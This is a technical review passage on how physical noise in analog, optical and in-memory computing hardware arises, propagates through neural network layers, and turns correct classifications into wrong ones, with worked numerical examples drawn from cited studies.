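The first term in Klein's formula, n, is photon shot noise. Even a steady beam of light delivers its photons at random moments, so the number that reaches a detector varies from one measurement to the next. The variance of this number equals its mean. If 100 photons arrive on average, the standard deviation is 10, or 10% of the signal. If 10,000 arrive on average, the standard deviation is 100, or 1%.

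The variance of photon shot noise is proportional to the mean, so a graph of one against the other is a straight line, with a slope of 1 on logarithmic axes. The SNR is the square root of the number of photons, so it has no upper limit, but doubling it takes four times as much light. Electric currents also have shot noise, because they consist of separate electrons.

Camera engineers have a standard test based on this law. According to *On the optimal measurement of conversion gain* (2023), they developed the photon transfer method in the 1970s to design and characterize image sensors. A sensor turns photons into electrons and reports them in digital counts. If one count stands for g electrons, the mean is A counts and the read noise has a standard deviation of σ_r counts, then:

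Var = σ_r² + A/g

If g is 2 electrons per count, a mean of 1,000 counts corresponds to 2,000 electrons. The shot noise is √2,000, about 44.7 electrons or 22.4 counts, so the variance is 500 counts², which equals A/g. The graph of variance against mean, called the photon transfer curve, is a straight line whose slope gives the readout gain and whose intercept gives the read noise.

The same test works for the cameras and detectors in optical neural networks. If the curve bends upward at high brightness, multiplicative noise is also present.

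Real sensors complicate the method. *StarDICE I* (2022), which calibrates a camera sensor for astronomy, describes an effect in thick sensors that strongly distorts the curve. It also estimates that measuring a single pixel's gain to 1% takes about 30,000 images. *On the optimal measurement of conversion gain* reports that the number of samples needed rises sharply in dim light, where the sensor's own noise hides the shot noise.

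Shot noise in an optical weighted sum need not depend on the size of the output. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (Garg, Lou and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that multiplies inputs by weights in a light detector. The standard deviation of its shot noise is proportional to the Euclidean norm of the weights times the Euclidean norm of the inputs, so the noise stays large when large positive and negative products cancel to give a small output.

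### Memory cells

A memory cell multiplies an input voltage by a stored conductance, and its noise can depend differently on each.

Thermal noise is the simplest case. *Noise-Enabled Event-Domain Computing for Memristive Neural Hardware* (2026) uses Nyquist's formula for the variance of the noise current, 4·k_B·T·G·Δf, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature, G the conductance and Δf the range of frequencies that the readout passes. For a cell with a conductance of 10 microsiemens at room temperature and a frequency range of 100 megahertz, the standard deviation is about 4 nanoamperes. An input of 0.1 volts drives 1 microampere through the cell, so the noise is 0.4% of the signal.

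The formula for thermal noise does not contain the input voltage, so the noise is additive with respect to the input. But its variance is proportional to the conductance, so a cell that stores a larger weight has more thermal noise.

Phase-change memory behaves in almost the opposite way. Petropoulos, Boybat and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Emulation of Memristive Crossbar Arrays for In-Memory Computing*, programmed 100 devices to conductances between 2 and 40 microsiemens and recorded the current through each for about 9 seconds, at 112,000 readings per second. They measured the noise using only the last second, because the drift had slowed by then.

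In one model, the noise power at frequency f is I²·Q/f, where I is the average current and Q measures how noisy the device is. For a given device, the noise amplitude is therefore proportional to the current and to the input voltage that drives it, which makes the noise multiplicative.

Q ranged from 0.000051 to 0.0011, with higher values at lower conductances. It would be the same for all devices if the noise were also proportional to the conductance. The conductances span a factor of 20 and Q a factor of about 22, so Q is roughly inversely proportional to conductance. At a fixed voltage, I² grows with the square of the conductance, so the variance, Q × I², grows roughly in proportion to the conductance.

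*Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin and colleagues, 2023) uses a more detailed formula, fitted to measurements on a large array of such devices. Let w be the conductance as a fraction of its maximum. The read noise relative to the stored conductance is 0.0088·w^(−0.65), capped at 0.2, times a time-dependent factor. Multiplying by w gives the absolute noise, which grows as w^0.35.

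To speed up their simulations, they replace this with the square root of w. Without the time factor, the two versions compare as follows:

| Stored weight w | Noise relative to the stored weight | Noise relative to the maximum weight | Square-root approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.88% | 0.88% |
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 0.54% | 0.44% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 0.39% | 0.28% |
| 0.01 | 17.6% | 0.18% | 0.09% |

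The approximation is exact at full weight but underestimates the noise by half at a hundredth of full weight. This matters because most weights in trained networks are small.

The time factor arises because the noise is strongest at low frequencies. A device that barely changes within a millisecond may change noticeably over an hour, so the variance depends on the observation time. With 250-nanosecond reads, the formula puts the noise of a cell at full weight at about 1.75% of the maximum conductance over the short pause between two multiplications, 4.2% after an hour and 5% after a year. Rasch and colleagues therefore draw new short-term noise for every multiplication but keep the slow part fixed while they run a test set.

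Their fit for programming error also falls between the two models that Xiao and colleagues compared, constant error and error proportional to conductance. The standard deviation of the error rises from 0.26 microsiemens for an empty cell to 1.06 for a full one.

### A fit to flash chips

Flash memory, which stores a weight as trapped electric charge, gives a similar result. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, needed a realistic noise model to study image generation on analog chips, and fitted one to measurements from several physical chips built on a 28-nanometer process. The model adds a random error to each weight and another to each output. The output error has a fixed size, while the variance of the weight error depends on the weight W:

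Var = α·|W| + b

The constant b is the error variance of a cell that stores zero, and α determines how fast the variance grows with the weight. Like the photon transfer curve, the formula is a constant plus a straight line, but the physical causes are different. The team determined α, b and the size of the output error from several hundred measured multiplications at each operating point. They then compared the model's errors with measurements from 100 chips and found an R² of 0.993.

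This is strong evidence that the model gives the right overall distribution of errors. It is weaker evidence for a linear dependence on |W|, because the comparison pools errors from many weights, and a somewhat different dependence might also have passed.

The formula α·|W| + b combines programming error, leakage, thermal noise and the random switching of single electron traps, so it does not describe read noise alone. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues keep the weight errors fixed while a network stays on a chip and redraw only the output error for each multiplication. Repeated runs on one simulated chip would therefore show purely additive noise.

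### Why converter errors count as additive

Many studies of analog hardware add noise of a constant size to every output. This is reasonable when the ADC causes most of the error. The ADC's steps all have the same width, so an output of 0.1 has about the same rounding error as an output of 1. If that error is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step of zero, its variance is one twelfth of the square of the step width.

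In *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling for Deep Learning Inference*, Rekhi, Zimmer and colleagues (2019) describe the error of a whole analog multiplier, including thermal noise and distortion, by its effective number of bits. This is the resolution of an ideal converter that would cause the same error variance. They assume that the error does not depend on the data.

In their model, weights and inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the converter has to cover the largest possible sum. With 8 products per conversion and 10 effective bits, a step is 8/512, or about 0.016, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.0045. A neuron with 512 inputs needs 64 such conversions. Their errors are independent, so the standard deviation of the total error is 8 times as large, or 0.036. With 128 products per conversion, the neuron would need only 4 conversions, but each step would be 16 times as wide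 and the standard deviation of the total error would be 0.144. Summing more products per conversion therefore reduces the number of conversions but increases the total error, even though no noise source in the model depends on the signal.

The assumption fails when an output exceeds the converter's range, because the error then grows with the signal. Repeated measurements can also miss the rounding error, because their variance appears to be zero if the physical noise is much smaller than one converter step.

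Rasch and colleagues combine both approaches in a model with additive output noise of about half a converter step and read noise in the cells. The read noise equals the output noise with only five cells at full weight and full input, so a purely additive model would leave out a large part of the error in a column with hundreds of active cells.

### Precision in bits

Hardware papers often express the total error in bits so that readers can compare an analog array with a digital chip. Garg and colleagues use the number of bits at which digital rounding would cause the same error variance. For outputs between 0 and 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.02, as in the neuron of the first section, this is about 4 bits.

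They tested this conversion in simulations of the image classifier ResNet-50. Noise equivalent to an average of 4.8 bits gave an accuracy of 73.2%, and rounding to the same number of bits gave 73.1%. The match was worse at 3.2 bits, where accuracy was 36.5% with noise and 39.1% with rounding.

Le Gallo and colleagues measured a precision close to that of 3-bit weights on their 64-core chip with one device per weight, and between 3 and 4 bits with two (each additional bit halves the error). Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, also give 3 to 4 bits as typical for the best computational memories. Their own phase-change array reached more than 5 bits for complete matrix multiplications, and more than 6 bits for cells in the most favorable states.

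They achieved this by placing a thin conducting film next to the phase-change material. In states with a disordered region, much of the read current bypasses that region through the film, which fluctuates less. The read noise relative to the conductance fell to about a quarter of that in a conventional device. (The paper calls this ratio the SNR, although it is the standard deviation divided by the signal, the inverse of the usual definition.)

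But the array has only 10 by 8 cells, and the team used a constant input voltage of 0.1 volts. The arrays on Le Gallo's chip have 256 by 256 cells, so their sums have many more terms and their wires carry more current. It is an open question whether the new cells keep their precision at that size.

### Between the two textbook cases

For a designer, the practical question is what a stronger signal gains. The laws above give different answers for the input and for the stored weight. This table lists the factor by which each noise variance grows when one of them doubles:

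| Noise | Input doubles | Stored weight doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Converter error | 1 | 1 |
| Thermal noise of a memory cell | 1 | 2 |
| Photon shot noise of the detected light | 2 | 2 |
| Weight error in the flash fit | 4 | between 1 and 2 |
| Read noise of phase-change memory | 4 | about 1.6 |
| Fluctuating laser | 4 | 4 |

Only the first and last rows are textbook cases. In the four rows between them, the noise grows with the weight, the input or both, but not always with the square of the signal.

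Doubling the signal improves the SNR by 2 divided by the square root of the factor in the table. For phase-change memory, a higher input voltage doesn't improve the SNR once read noise dominates, because signal and noise grow in proportion. Using twice the conductance to represent the same weight improves the SNR by a factor of about 1.6, but only until the cell reaches its maximum conductance.

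## Does noise build up as a signal passes through a network?

Noise can build up from layer to layer, but it doesn't have to. Each analog layer adds its own noise and passes on the noise it receives, multiplied by a factor that depends on the weights and the slope of the activation function. If this factor is below 1, noise from earlier layers fades, and if it is above 1, that noise grows until the activation function limits it. The useful signal usually shrinks or grows along with the noise, though, so a small factor isn't always an advantage.

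### Two statistics of the weights

By the rules for sums given earlier, a weighted sum multiplies the variance of additive noise by (Σw)² if all its inputs share the noise (correlated noise), and by Σw² if each input has its own (uncorrelated noise). With N inputs, these factors equal N²μ² and Nη, where μ is the mean weight and η is the mean squared weight.

Three neurons with 200 inputs each show how far apart the two terms can lie:

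| Weights | Term for correlated noise, N²μ² | Term for uncorrelated noise, Nη |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 100 of 0.1 and 100 of −0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 150 of 0.1 and 50 of −0.1 | 100 | 2 |

The neuron in the top row averages its inputs, so it passes on only 0.5% of the variance of uncorrelated noise. With 2,000 inputs, it would pass on 0.05%. Correlated noise passes through in full, no matter how wide the layer is.

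The neuron with balanced weights instead adds a shared error as often as it subtracts it, so the error cancels completely, but the neuron doubles the variance of uncorrelated noise. Semenova and Brunner show that when correlated and uncorrelated noise have equal intensity, correlated noise does more damage if Nμ² is larger than η.

Wide layers average out uncorrelated noise only if the weights shrink in inverse proportion to the width, and they often shrink more slowly. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026) uses the standard recipe for a network's random weights before training, in which the variance of the weights is inversely proportional to the width. The sum of the squared weights is then about the same at any width, so a wider layer doesn't reduce the noise.

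Neither statistic is needed for correlated multiplicative noise, which scales the whole sum by the same factor.

### Why the ends of a network matter

In 2019, Semenova and colleagues simulated a network with one input neuron, two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, and one output neuron. The neurons were linear and the weights within a layer were equal, so each neuron averaged the layer before it. This averaging removed nearly all the uncorrelated noise from the hidden layers. Most of the remaining noise came from the input and output neurons.

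All 200 neurons in the next layer receive the same error from the input neuron, so even uncorrelated noise in that neuron becomes correlated, and later averaging can't remove it. The output neuron's error is added after the last average, so it isn't reduced either. With only uncorrelated noise, the output therefore has about the variance of two noisy neurons in a row, and its SNR is about 71% of a single neuron's, even though the network has 402 neurons.

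The team also found that keeping only 1% of the connections between the hidden layers hardly changed the SNR, because the output neuron still averaged 200 neurons. When the output neuron kept only 1% of its own connections, and so averaged two neurons, the SNR fell under uncorrelated noise.

Correlated noise did more harm because every hidden layer adds some and averaging doesn't remove it. Even so, the SNR took about 20 layers to fall to half that of a network with one hidden layer.

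Most classifiers have hundreds of inputs and several outputs, so their ends are not such narrow bottlenecks. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) added noise to one layer at a time, in networks trained with and without noise, and recorded the level at which accuracy had fallen halfway to random guessing. In LeNet-5, a small image classifier, the first and last layers tolerated less additive noise than the inner layers, but only when the network used batch normalization, which rescales each layer's signals to a standard range. Without it, the last two layers were exceptionally robust. The researchers attribute this to the small number of noisy values in the output layer and the large number of weights before it, which can produce a strong signal.

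### From one layer to the next

Let v be the variance of the noise in a neuron's weighted sum, and s the slope of the activation function at that sum. After the activation function, the variance is about s²·v. The neuron then adds its own noise with variance n, which is 2D_A + 2D_M·x² for an output x. The next layer multiplies all of this by its weight term G, which is Nη for uncorrelated and N²μ² for correlated noise:

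v_next = G·(s²·v + n)

Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the noise from earlier layers by G·s². With a weight term G of 2 and a slope s of 0.5, the factor is 0.5, and about a thousandth of the variance is left after ten layers. With the same weights and a slope of 1, the variance would grow about a thousandfold over ten layers.

Noise from early layers is multiplied the most times because it passes through every later layer. According to *Wireless Physical Neural Networks (WPNNs)* (2026), this limits the useful depth of networks that compute with radio signals. Their weights have to amplify the signal to make up for losses during transmission, which makes noise from early layers grow exponentially.

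But amplification also strengthens the signal. Suppose the outputs for two different inputs differ by 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the next layer adds fresh noise of the same size. If that layer first triples its input, the difference becomes 0.3 and the noise 0.063, so the ratio of difference to noise falls only from 5 to 4.7. If it instead shrinks its input to a third, the difference becomes 0.033 and the noise 0.021, so the ratio falls to 1.6 even though the noise is lower than with tripling.

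In an untrained network with random weights, the average of G·s² determines whether a small change in the input fades or grows with depth. According to *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026), when this average is 1, which researchers call the edge of chaos, differences between inputs survive to any depth and very deep networks can be trained without special measures. A designer who pushes this average well below 1 to suppress noise also makes the differences between inputs fade.

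### When noise stops growing

Semenova and colleagues (2021) concluded that noise generally stays bounded as depth increases, and that it does not accumulate if the slope of the activation function never exceeds 1. They derived this for networks with uniform weights of 1/N. With these weights, the term for correlated noise is exactly 1 and the term for uncorrelated noise is almost 0, so only the squared slope remains.

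They tested the idea on networks with up to 12 layers, additive uncorrelated noise, and a sigmoid activation function with adjustable steepness. When the sigmoid's maximum slope was 1, the variance stayed about the same in all layers. When it was 1.5, the variance of signals in the middle of the range grew by a factor of about 2.25 per layer at first, then more slowly until it reached a limit. Steeper sigmoids had a higher limit and reached it in fewer layers.

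The limit exists because a sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1. Large fluctuations reach the ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. A ReLU's output has no upper bound, so its noise has no similar limit.

Three things weaken the conclusion. Bounded noise can still be far too high, since an output between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of up to 0.5. The simulation also had no correlated noise, and the calculation neglects the correlated noise that each layer adds. At a slope of 1 nothing removes that noise, which is why the linear network's SNR fell with depth in the 2019 results.

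The useful signal also shrinks. With uniform weights, no bias and a maximum slope of 1, inputs between 0 and 1 give outputs between 0.15 and 0.85 after one hidden layer and between 0.35 and 0.65 after ten. The noise variance stays constant, but the outputs for different inputs are closer together. An SNR calculated from the mean output hides most of this loss, because the mean includes a constant offset of 0.5.

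A steeper sigmoid avoids this shrinking but keeps only a coarse version of the signal. With a maximum slope of 1.5, repeated layers push every signal toward about 0.13 or 0.87. The slope at those values is 0.44, so each layer reduces the variance of the incoming noise to about a fifth. Like a digital wire, the network then suppresses noise but can distinguish only two values.

Ferreira de Lima, Tait and colleagues (2019), in *Noise Analysis of Photonic Modulator Neurons*, propose using this effect deliberately. Their optical neurons detect light and use the resulting current to control a modulator, whose transmission follows an S-shaped curve. If zeros and ones fall on the flat parts of the curve, the output is less noisy than the input. Suppose each neuron passes on a fraction T² of the noise variance, relative to the signal, and adds variance n. In a long chain, the variance settles at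 n/(1 − T²), which is 1.25n for T² = 0.2 and 100n for T² = 0.99. With a linear modulator, T is 1, so the variance keeps growing and the SNR eventually falls to zero.

Semenova and colleagues also applied their theory to three trained networks, which classified digits, classified clothing and predicted a chaotic time series. For trained weights, their formula multiplies the squared slope by Nη, so a slope below 1 is no longer enough to keep noise from building up. The formula predicted the SNR of the outputs well in all three cases. But each network had only two hidden layers, so we can learn little from these results about trained networks with many layers.

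### Where noise does the most harm in trained networks

Maksimov and colleagues added uncorrelated noise to one hidden layer at a time in small trained digit classifiers with one to three hidden layers. Each hidden layer had between 10 and 350 sigmoid neurons.

With one hidden layer of 20 neurons, the network recognized about 94% of the digits without noise. Additive noise after the activation function had almost no effect up to an intensity D of about 0.01, but reduced accuracy to 31.6% at D = 1. Multiplicative noise began to reduce accuracy at about D = 0.1, and accuracy fell to 47.8% at D = 1. Random guessing would give about 10%.

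The square law explains this order. At the same intensity, multiplicative noise has x² times the variance of additive noise. A sigmoid's output x is never larger than 1, so multiplicative noise is never the stronger of the two when their intensities are equal. In the optical experiment that inspired these studies, the multiplicative intensity D_M was about ten times the additive intensity D_A, but both were far below the levels that reduced accuracy here.

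In the deeper networks, noise in an early hidden layer reduced accuracy more than the same noise in a later one. Maksimov and colleagues explain this with the weight term Nη, which was between about 13 and 54 for every weight matrix in the networks with 20 neurons per layer. They argue that because these values are all above 1, the noise variance grows at each layer, and early noise passes through more layers.

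This explanation leaves out the slope of the activation function. A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so it reduces the variance to a sixteenth or less. The values from 45 to 54 also belong to the weights between the image and the first hidden layer, where there is no earlier noise to amplify.

Between hidden layers, the weight term was 13.3 to 17.3, which gives a factor of at most 0.8 to 1.1 per layer. In a wider network, with hidden layers of 350, 250 and 200 neurons, the factors are at most 0.56 and 0.32. Only the last weight matrix clearly amplifies the noise, because no sigmoid follows it before the network compares its outputs. Multiplying these factors shows how much the variance could grow between the noisy layer and the output sums, assuming the greatest slope everywhere and independent noise in the neurons of each layer:

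| Noise added to | 20-20-20 network | 350-250-200 network |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 21 | 1.2 |
| Second hidden layer | 25 | 2.2 |
| Third hidden layer | 24 | 6.8 |

By this calculation, the position of the noise should hardly matter in the narrow network, and early noise should be the least harmful in the wide one. The simulations showed the opposite for both, so the average weights can't be the whole explanation.

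One likely reason is that a layer's neurons all receive the same noisy inputs, so their errors are not independent, and later weights may add those errors up. Another is that the slope formula only works for small noise. At D = 1, additive noise in the first hidden layer of the narrow network causes a standard deviation of about 5 in the next layer's sums, while a sigmoid rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between sums of −2.2 and 2.2. Many of the next layer's neurons then switch almost at random, whereas noise in the last hidden layer does not pass through another sigmoid.

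The wider networks tolerated more noise, which fits their smaller weight terms. Maksimov and colleagues attribute it to averaging over more neurons.

### Noise before and after the activation function

The networks of Maksimov and colleagues were more accurate with noise before the activation function than after it. When the noise comes first, the sigmoid reduces it before it reaches any weights. For example, if noise raises or lowers a sum of 4 by 1, the output changes only from 0.98 to 0.99 or 0.95.

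Multiplicative noise also became more damaging than additive noise. A weighted sum can be much larger than 1, so the multiplier x² no longer keeps multiplicative noise below additive noise. The damage depends mostly on how often the noise changes the sign of the sum, because this moves the output to the other half of the sigmoid. At D = 1, additive noise reverses the sign of a sum of 4 in about 0.2% of runs, while multiplicative noise reverses it in 24% of runs, whatever the size of the sum.

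With additive noise before the activation function, the most vulnerable layer also changed, and the weight statistics no longer predicted which one it was.

For memory arrays, noise before the activation function is the more realistic case, because read noise and converter errors affect the sum, and digital circuits often apply the activation function afterwards. But the protection against this noise comes from the sigmoid, so it doesn't carry over to networks with ReLUs.

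### Networks with dozens of layers

The trained networks above all had only a few layers. *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025), which presents a simulator for in-memory computing, tests the 54 layers of the image classifier ResNet-50. The simulated memory cells deviated from their intended conductances by 2% or 4%, depending on their state. The typical error of a layer's output averaged 1.01, varied by only 0.16 between layers, and did not steadily increase with depth. These deviations are fixed, whereas noise changes from run to run, but errors from both travel through later layers in a similar way.

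Errors vary more between layers in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The simulator showed this in the image transformer Swin-T, where a few layers had especially high errors. *ABNAT* (2026), a paper on training transformers for analog hardware, argues that errors accumulate because each layer builds on the previous layer's results.

*Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators* (2026) converted a text transformer to simulated analog hardware one layer at a time and measured the increase in perplexity, a score that rises as a model's text predictions get worse. Converting one weight matrix in the first block raised perplexity by 33.1, while converting the matrix with the same role in any of the third to eleventh blocks raised it by less than 0.22. If noise built up steadily with depth, the increase would change gradually from block to block,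 so this result suggests that the effect depends on the individual layer. However, testing one layer at a time can't show how errors from several layers combine.

### Equal accuracy, different noise

Networks that perform the same task equally well can also have very different weights. Kolesnikov and Semenova trained two convolutional networks of the same design on handwritten digits. Without noise, they classified 92.3% and 92.1% of the test images correctly. With correlated additive noise of the same intensity after the convolutional layer, some of their output variances differed by orders of magnitude.

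The two networks have nearly the same mean square of the weights. Nη averages 4,851 over the ten outputs in one and 5,173 in the other, so uncorrelated additive noise affects them about equally. The term for correlated noise, N²μ², differs far more. For the digit 1 output, it is 434,192 in one network and 791 in the other. At D_A = 0.001, these values give noise standard deviations of 29 and 1.3.

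Averaged over all ten outputs, the difference is only a factor of 3.4. The outputs of a single network can differ just as much. In the second network, the values range from 791 to 258,406. A designer therefore needs to calculate N²μ² for each output neuron separately. Using the mean of the whole matrix would give about 6,000 for this network, far below the actual average of 73,747, because the positive and negative weight sums of different outputs partly cancel.

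Training without noise doesn't directly limit these sums, since accuracy depends only on the noise-free outputs. Two networks can therefore reach the same accuracy with very different weight sums, and a test without noise won't show which one is more vulnerable to noise.

### Networks with feedback

Some networks feed their outputs back as inputs for the next time step. Such a loop acts like a chain of identical layers, one per step, so noise can circulate indefinitely.

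Semenova and colleagues studied this in 2019 with a layer of 200 linear neurons with adjustable feedback strength β. Each trip around the loop multiplies the variance of old correlated noise by β², so the total variance follows the same formula as the chain of optical neurons, with β² in place of T². It settles at 1.3 times the variance added per step at β = 0.5, and at 5.3 times at β = 0.9. As β approached 1, the SNR fell to zero for every type of noise. Ferreira de Lima and colleagues suggest connecting an optical neuron to itself to imitate an infinitely long chain, so that engineers can test whether noise accumulates without building the chain.

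An echo-state network that predicts a time series can be closed in another way, by using each prediction as the next input. Semenova did this with a network whose reservoir neurons used the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. She considered the signal lost when the mean squared error exceeded 0.5. With noise in the reservoir, this happened at the following intensities:

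| Noise in the reservoir | Intensity at which the signal is lost |
|---|---|
| Correlated additive | Very low, almost immediately |
| Uncorrelated additive | 0.0025 |
| Uncorrelated multiplicative | 0.004 |
| Correlated multiplicative | Above 0.05 |

Correlated additive noise is the worst because of this network's readout weights, for which N²μ² is 4.2 and Nη is 0.2. Part of the loss comes from the task, because small errors in a chaotic series grow even with a perfect predictor. Closing the loop raised the mean squared error from 0.0004 to 0.054 before Semenova added any noise.

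She also reports that a noise intensity of only 10⁻²⁰ can destroy the signal completely. This happens when the reservoir neurons are linear, each has its own noise, and training has produced enormous output weights. Feeding the output back into the network is not the cause, since the loss already occurs when the network receives the correct series as input.

In two of her three linear networks, the output weights were typically almost a billion in size, and the positive and negative weights cancelled nearly perfectly. In one of these networks, the squared weights add up to 3·10²⁰, so uncorrelated noise with an intensity of 10⁻²⁰ causes an output variance of about 6 in a signal with a range of about 1. The weights themselves add up to only 1.5, so correlated additive noise with an intensity of 10⁻³ contributes a variance of just 0.004 through the readout. The third linear network had smaller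 weights, and by the same calculation noise with an intensity of 10⁻²⁰ would not harm it. The networks with sigmoid reservoirs also had large weights, but in the one with random connections, it would take a noise intensity of about 10⁻¹⁴ to lose the signal.

The enormous weights probably arise because all the reservoir neurons receive the same input with the same weight. Their outputs are nearly identical, so the training method has to magnify tiny differences between them for the network to make predictions. Semenova's preliminary analysis suggests that adding a bias could solve the problem.

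Noise of this intensity has a standard deviation of about 10⁻¹⁰. Rounding to 32 bits, a common format in digital computers, causes errors of up to 6·10⁻⁸ in numbers slightly above 1. These two linear networks would therefore also fail on a digital computer that rounded their neurons' outputs to 32 bits.

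## When does noise turn a right answer into a wrong one?

In a classifier, noise turns a right answer into a wrong one when it lifts another output above the correct one. The noise in the difference between the two highest outputs must exceed the gap between them, called the decision margin. A network with wide margins can therefore be reliable even when its outputs are very noisy, while narrow margins lead to mistakes even at a high SNR. Errors shared by all outputs usually do no harm.

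### From variance to errors

Let x₁ be the highest noise-free output and x₂ the runner-up, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of their noise. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the difference between the outputs has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²). For Gaussian noise, the chance that the runner-up overtakes the winner is:

P(flip) = Φ(−(x₁ − x₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

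Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−2) is 2.3%. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (Yashwanth, 2025) derives the same formula for two outputs with equal noise.

Suppose each output has 10% multiplicative noise. Outputs of 1.0 and 0.5 then have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.05, and the standard deviation of their difference is 0.112. The gap of 0.5 is 4.5 times that standard deviation, so the answer flips about 4 times in a million runs. If the smaller output is 0.9 instead, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.135 and the gap is 0.1, so the answer flips in 23% of runs.

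| Runner-up (winner is 1.0) | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.0004% |
| 0.6 | 0.117 | 0.03% |
| 0.7 | 0.122 | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.128 | 5.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.135 | 23% |

The noise grows by only a fifth from the top row to the bottom, so nearly all of the change comes from the margin.

With more than two classes, noise can push any rival's output above the winner's, and the total chance of a flip is at most the sum of the chances for each rival. Nine rivals with outputs of 0.5 would cause at most 35 flips per million runs on average. A flip can also correct a mistake, because the noise-free winner is sometimes the wrong class.

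### Why the SNR does not give the error rate

Every output in the table has an SNR of 10, yet the flip rate ranges from 4 in a million to 23%. It is 10% only when the runner-up is about 83% of the winner. This contradicts the 2021 paper by Semenova and colleagues, which states that a digit classifier that is perfect without noise would misclassify 10% of the time at an SNR of 10.

The statement doesn't hold under either definition of SNR. The paper's formula divides the mean by the standard deviation, but one sentence describes the SNR as based on the variance. If the SNR of 10 meant the squared mean divided by the variance, the noise would be 32% of the signal, and the flip rate would be 8% for a runner-up at 0.5 and 41% for one at 0.9. The paper uses the statement only as motivation, and its results on how noise spreads don't depend on it.

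A high SNR can also accompany a high error rate, because adding a constant to every output raises the SNR without widening the gaps between outputs. If two outputs are 1.0 and 0.9, and each has independent additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise reverses their order in 24% of runs. Adding 9 to both raises the larger output's SNR from 10 to 100, but the noise still reverses their order in 24% of runs.

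Conversely, a device can compute something far from what it was designed to compute and still give the right answers. *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (2026) simulated optical chips with manufacturing errors that sorted banknotes into two classes. One method reached an average accuracy of 98.1% even though the circuits matched their design with a fidelity of only 58.7%. At that level of manufacturing error, the typical shift in the score difference exceeded the margin for 1.3% to 1.7% of the test samples with three of the methods, compared with 18.2% with a fourth.

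### Errors that all outputs share

Adding the same offset c to every output never changes their ranking, however large c is, because (x₁ + c) − (x₂ + c) = x₁ − x₂.

A common gain multiplies every output, and therefore every gap, by the same factor. A gain of 0.7 shrinks the margin by 30% but doesn't change which output is highest. The ranking changes only if the gain is negative, which reverses the order. In the model used so far, the gain is 1 + √(2D_M)·ξ, so it is negative with probability Φ(−1/√(2D_M)). At 10% noise, this practically never happens.

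Partly shared noise causes fewer flips than independent noise, but it still causes some. In the example with outputs of 1.0 and 0.9, a correlation of 0.9 between the two errors would lower the standard deviation of the difference from 0.135 to 0.044 and the flip rate from 23% to about 1%.

This applies only to errors shared by the outputs themselves. An offset shared by the neurons in an earlier layer reaches each output through different weights, as in the networks of Kolesnikov and Semenova. If the weights into one output sum to 3 and the weights into another sum to −1, an offset of 0.1 moves the first by 0.3 and the second by −0.1, which changes the gap by 0.4. A gain error shared by the last hidden layer is less dangerous because it scales all the output sums equally, except for their biases, which it leaves unchanged.

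Yashwanth tested the formula for independent noise on a graphics processor, a digital chip whose rounding errors depend on the order in which it adds numbers. He multiplied random inputs by random matrices 10,000 times, treated the 1,024 results as class scores, and compared the answers from two ways of doing the same calculation. The formula predicted that the answer would change in 1.36% of trials for one 16-bit number format and 0.17% for another, but he observed no changes in either.

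He attributes this to errors that the outputs share, citing the matrix of covariances, which measure how the errors of each pair of outputs vary together. Entries for pairs of different outputs made up 9% of the matrix's total size in one format and 47% in the other. But with so many outputs and only 10,000 trials, chance alone would raise this share to about 89% even if the errors were independent and Gaussian. The lower shares suggest instead that rounding leaves most outputs unchanged and occasionally moves one by a whole step, so it rarely changes either of the two highest outputs. The test is better evidence against Gaussian noise than for shared errors.

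### Accuracy thresholds for digit recognition

In *Impact of white noise in artificial neural networks trained for classification*, Semenova and Brunner (2024) measured how much noise a small trained classifier tolerates. Their network had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 20 sigmoid neurons and ten outputs, and recognized 95.17% of the test digits without noise. They added each of the four kinds of noise to the hidden layer or the output layer.

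Accuracy hardly changed for any kind of noise with √(2D) below 0.2 (an intensity D of 0.02). Above that, additive noise in the hidden layer reduced accuracy markedly, while additive noise in the output layer had almost no effect. Multiplicative noise in either layer reduced accuracy only when √(2D) exceeded about 0.4. The strongest noise in the group's optical network had a √(2D) of about 0.045, far below both thresholds.

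The threshold for multiplicative noise lies close to the point where negative gains begin to matter:

| √(2D_M) | Chance of a negative gain |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.3 | 0.04% |
| 0.4 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 16% |

When all the outputs share the same multiplicative noise, only a negative gain can change the answer. Accuracy should therefore look flat up to a noise level of about 0.4, then fall to about 80% at a level of 1. This prediction is less exact when each output has its own noise, because a rival can overtake the winner before the winner's gain reaches zero. But if the rivals' outputs are close to zero, the winner's gain has to fall almost to zero for that to happen.

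Semenova and Brunner say additive noise in the output layer is harmless because it shifts all outputs by the same amount, so the highest output stays the highest. This explanation applies only to correlated noise, but they found that uncorrelated noise did almost no harm either.

Their conclusions offer a better explanation for the uncorrelated case, which is that the correct output of a well-trained network is usually far above the others. This explanation requires margins several units wide. With independent noise of standard deviation 1 on each output, an output 5 units below the correct one overtakes it in only 0.02% of runs, but an output 1 unit below does so in 24%.

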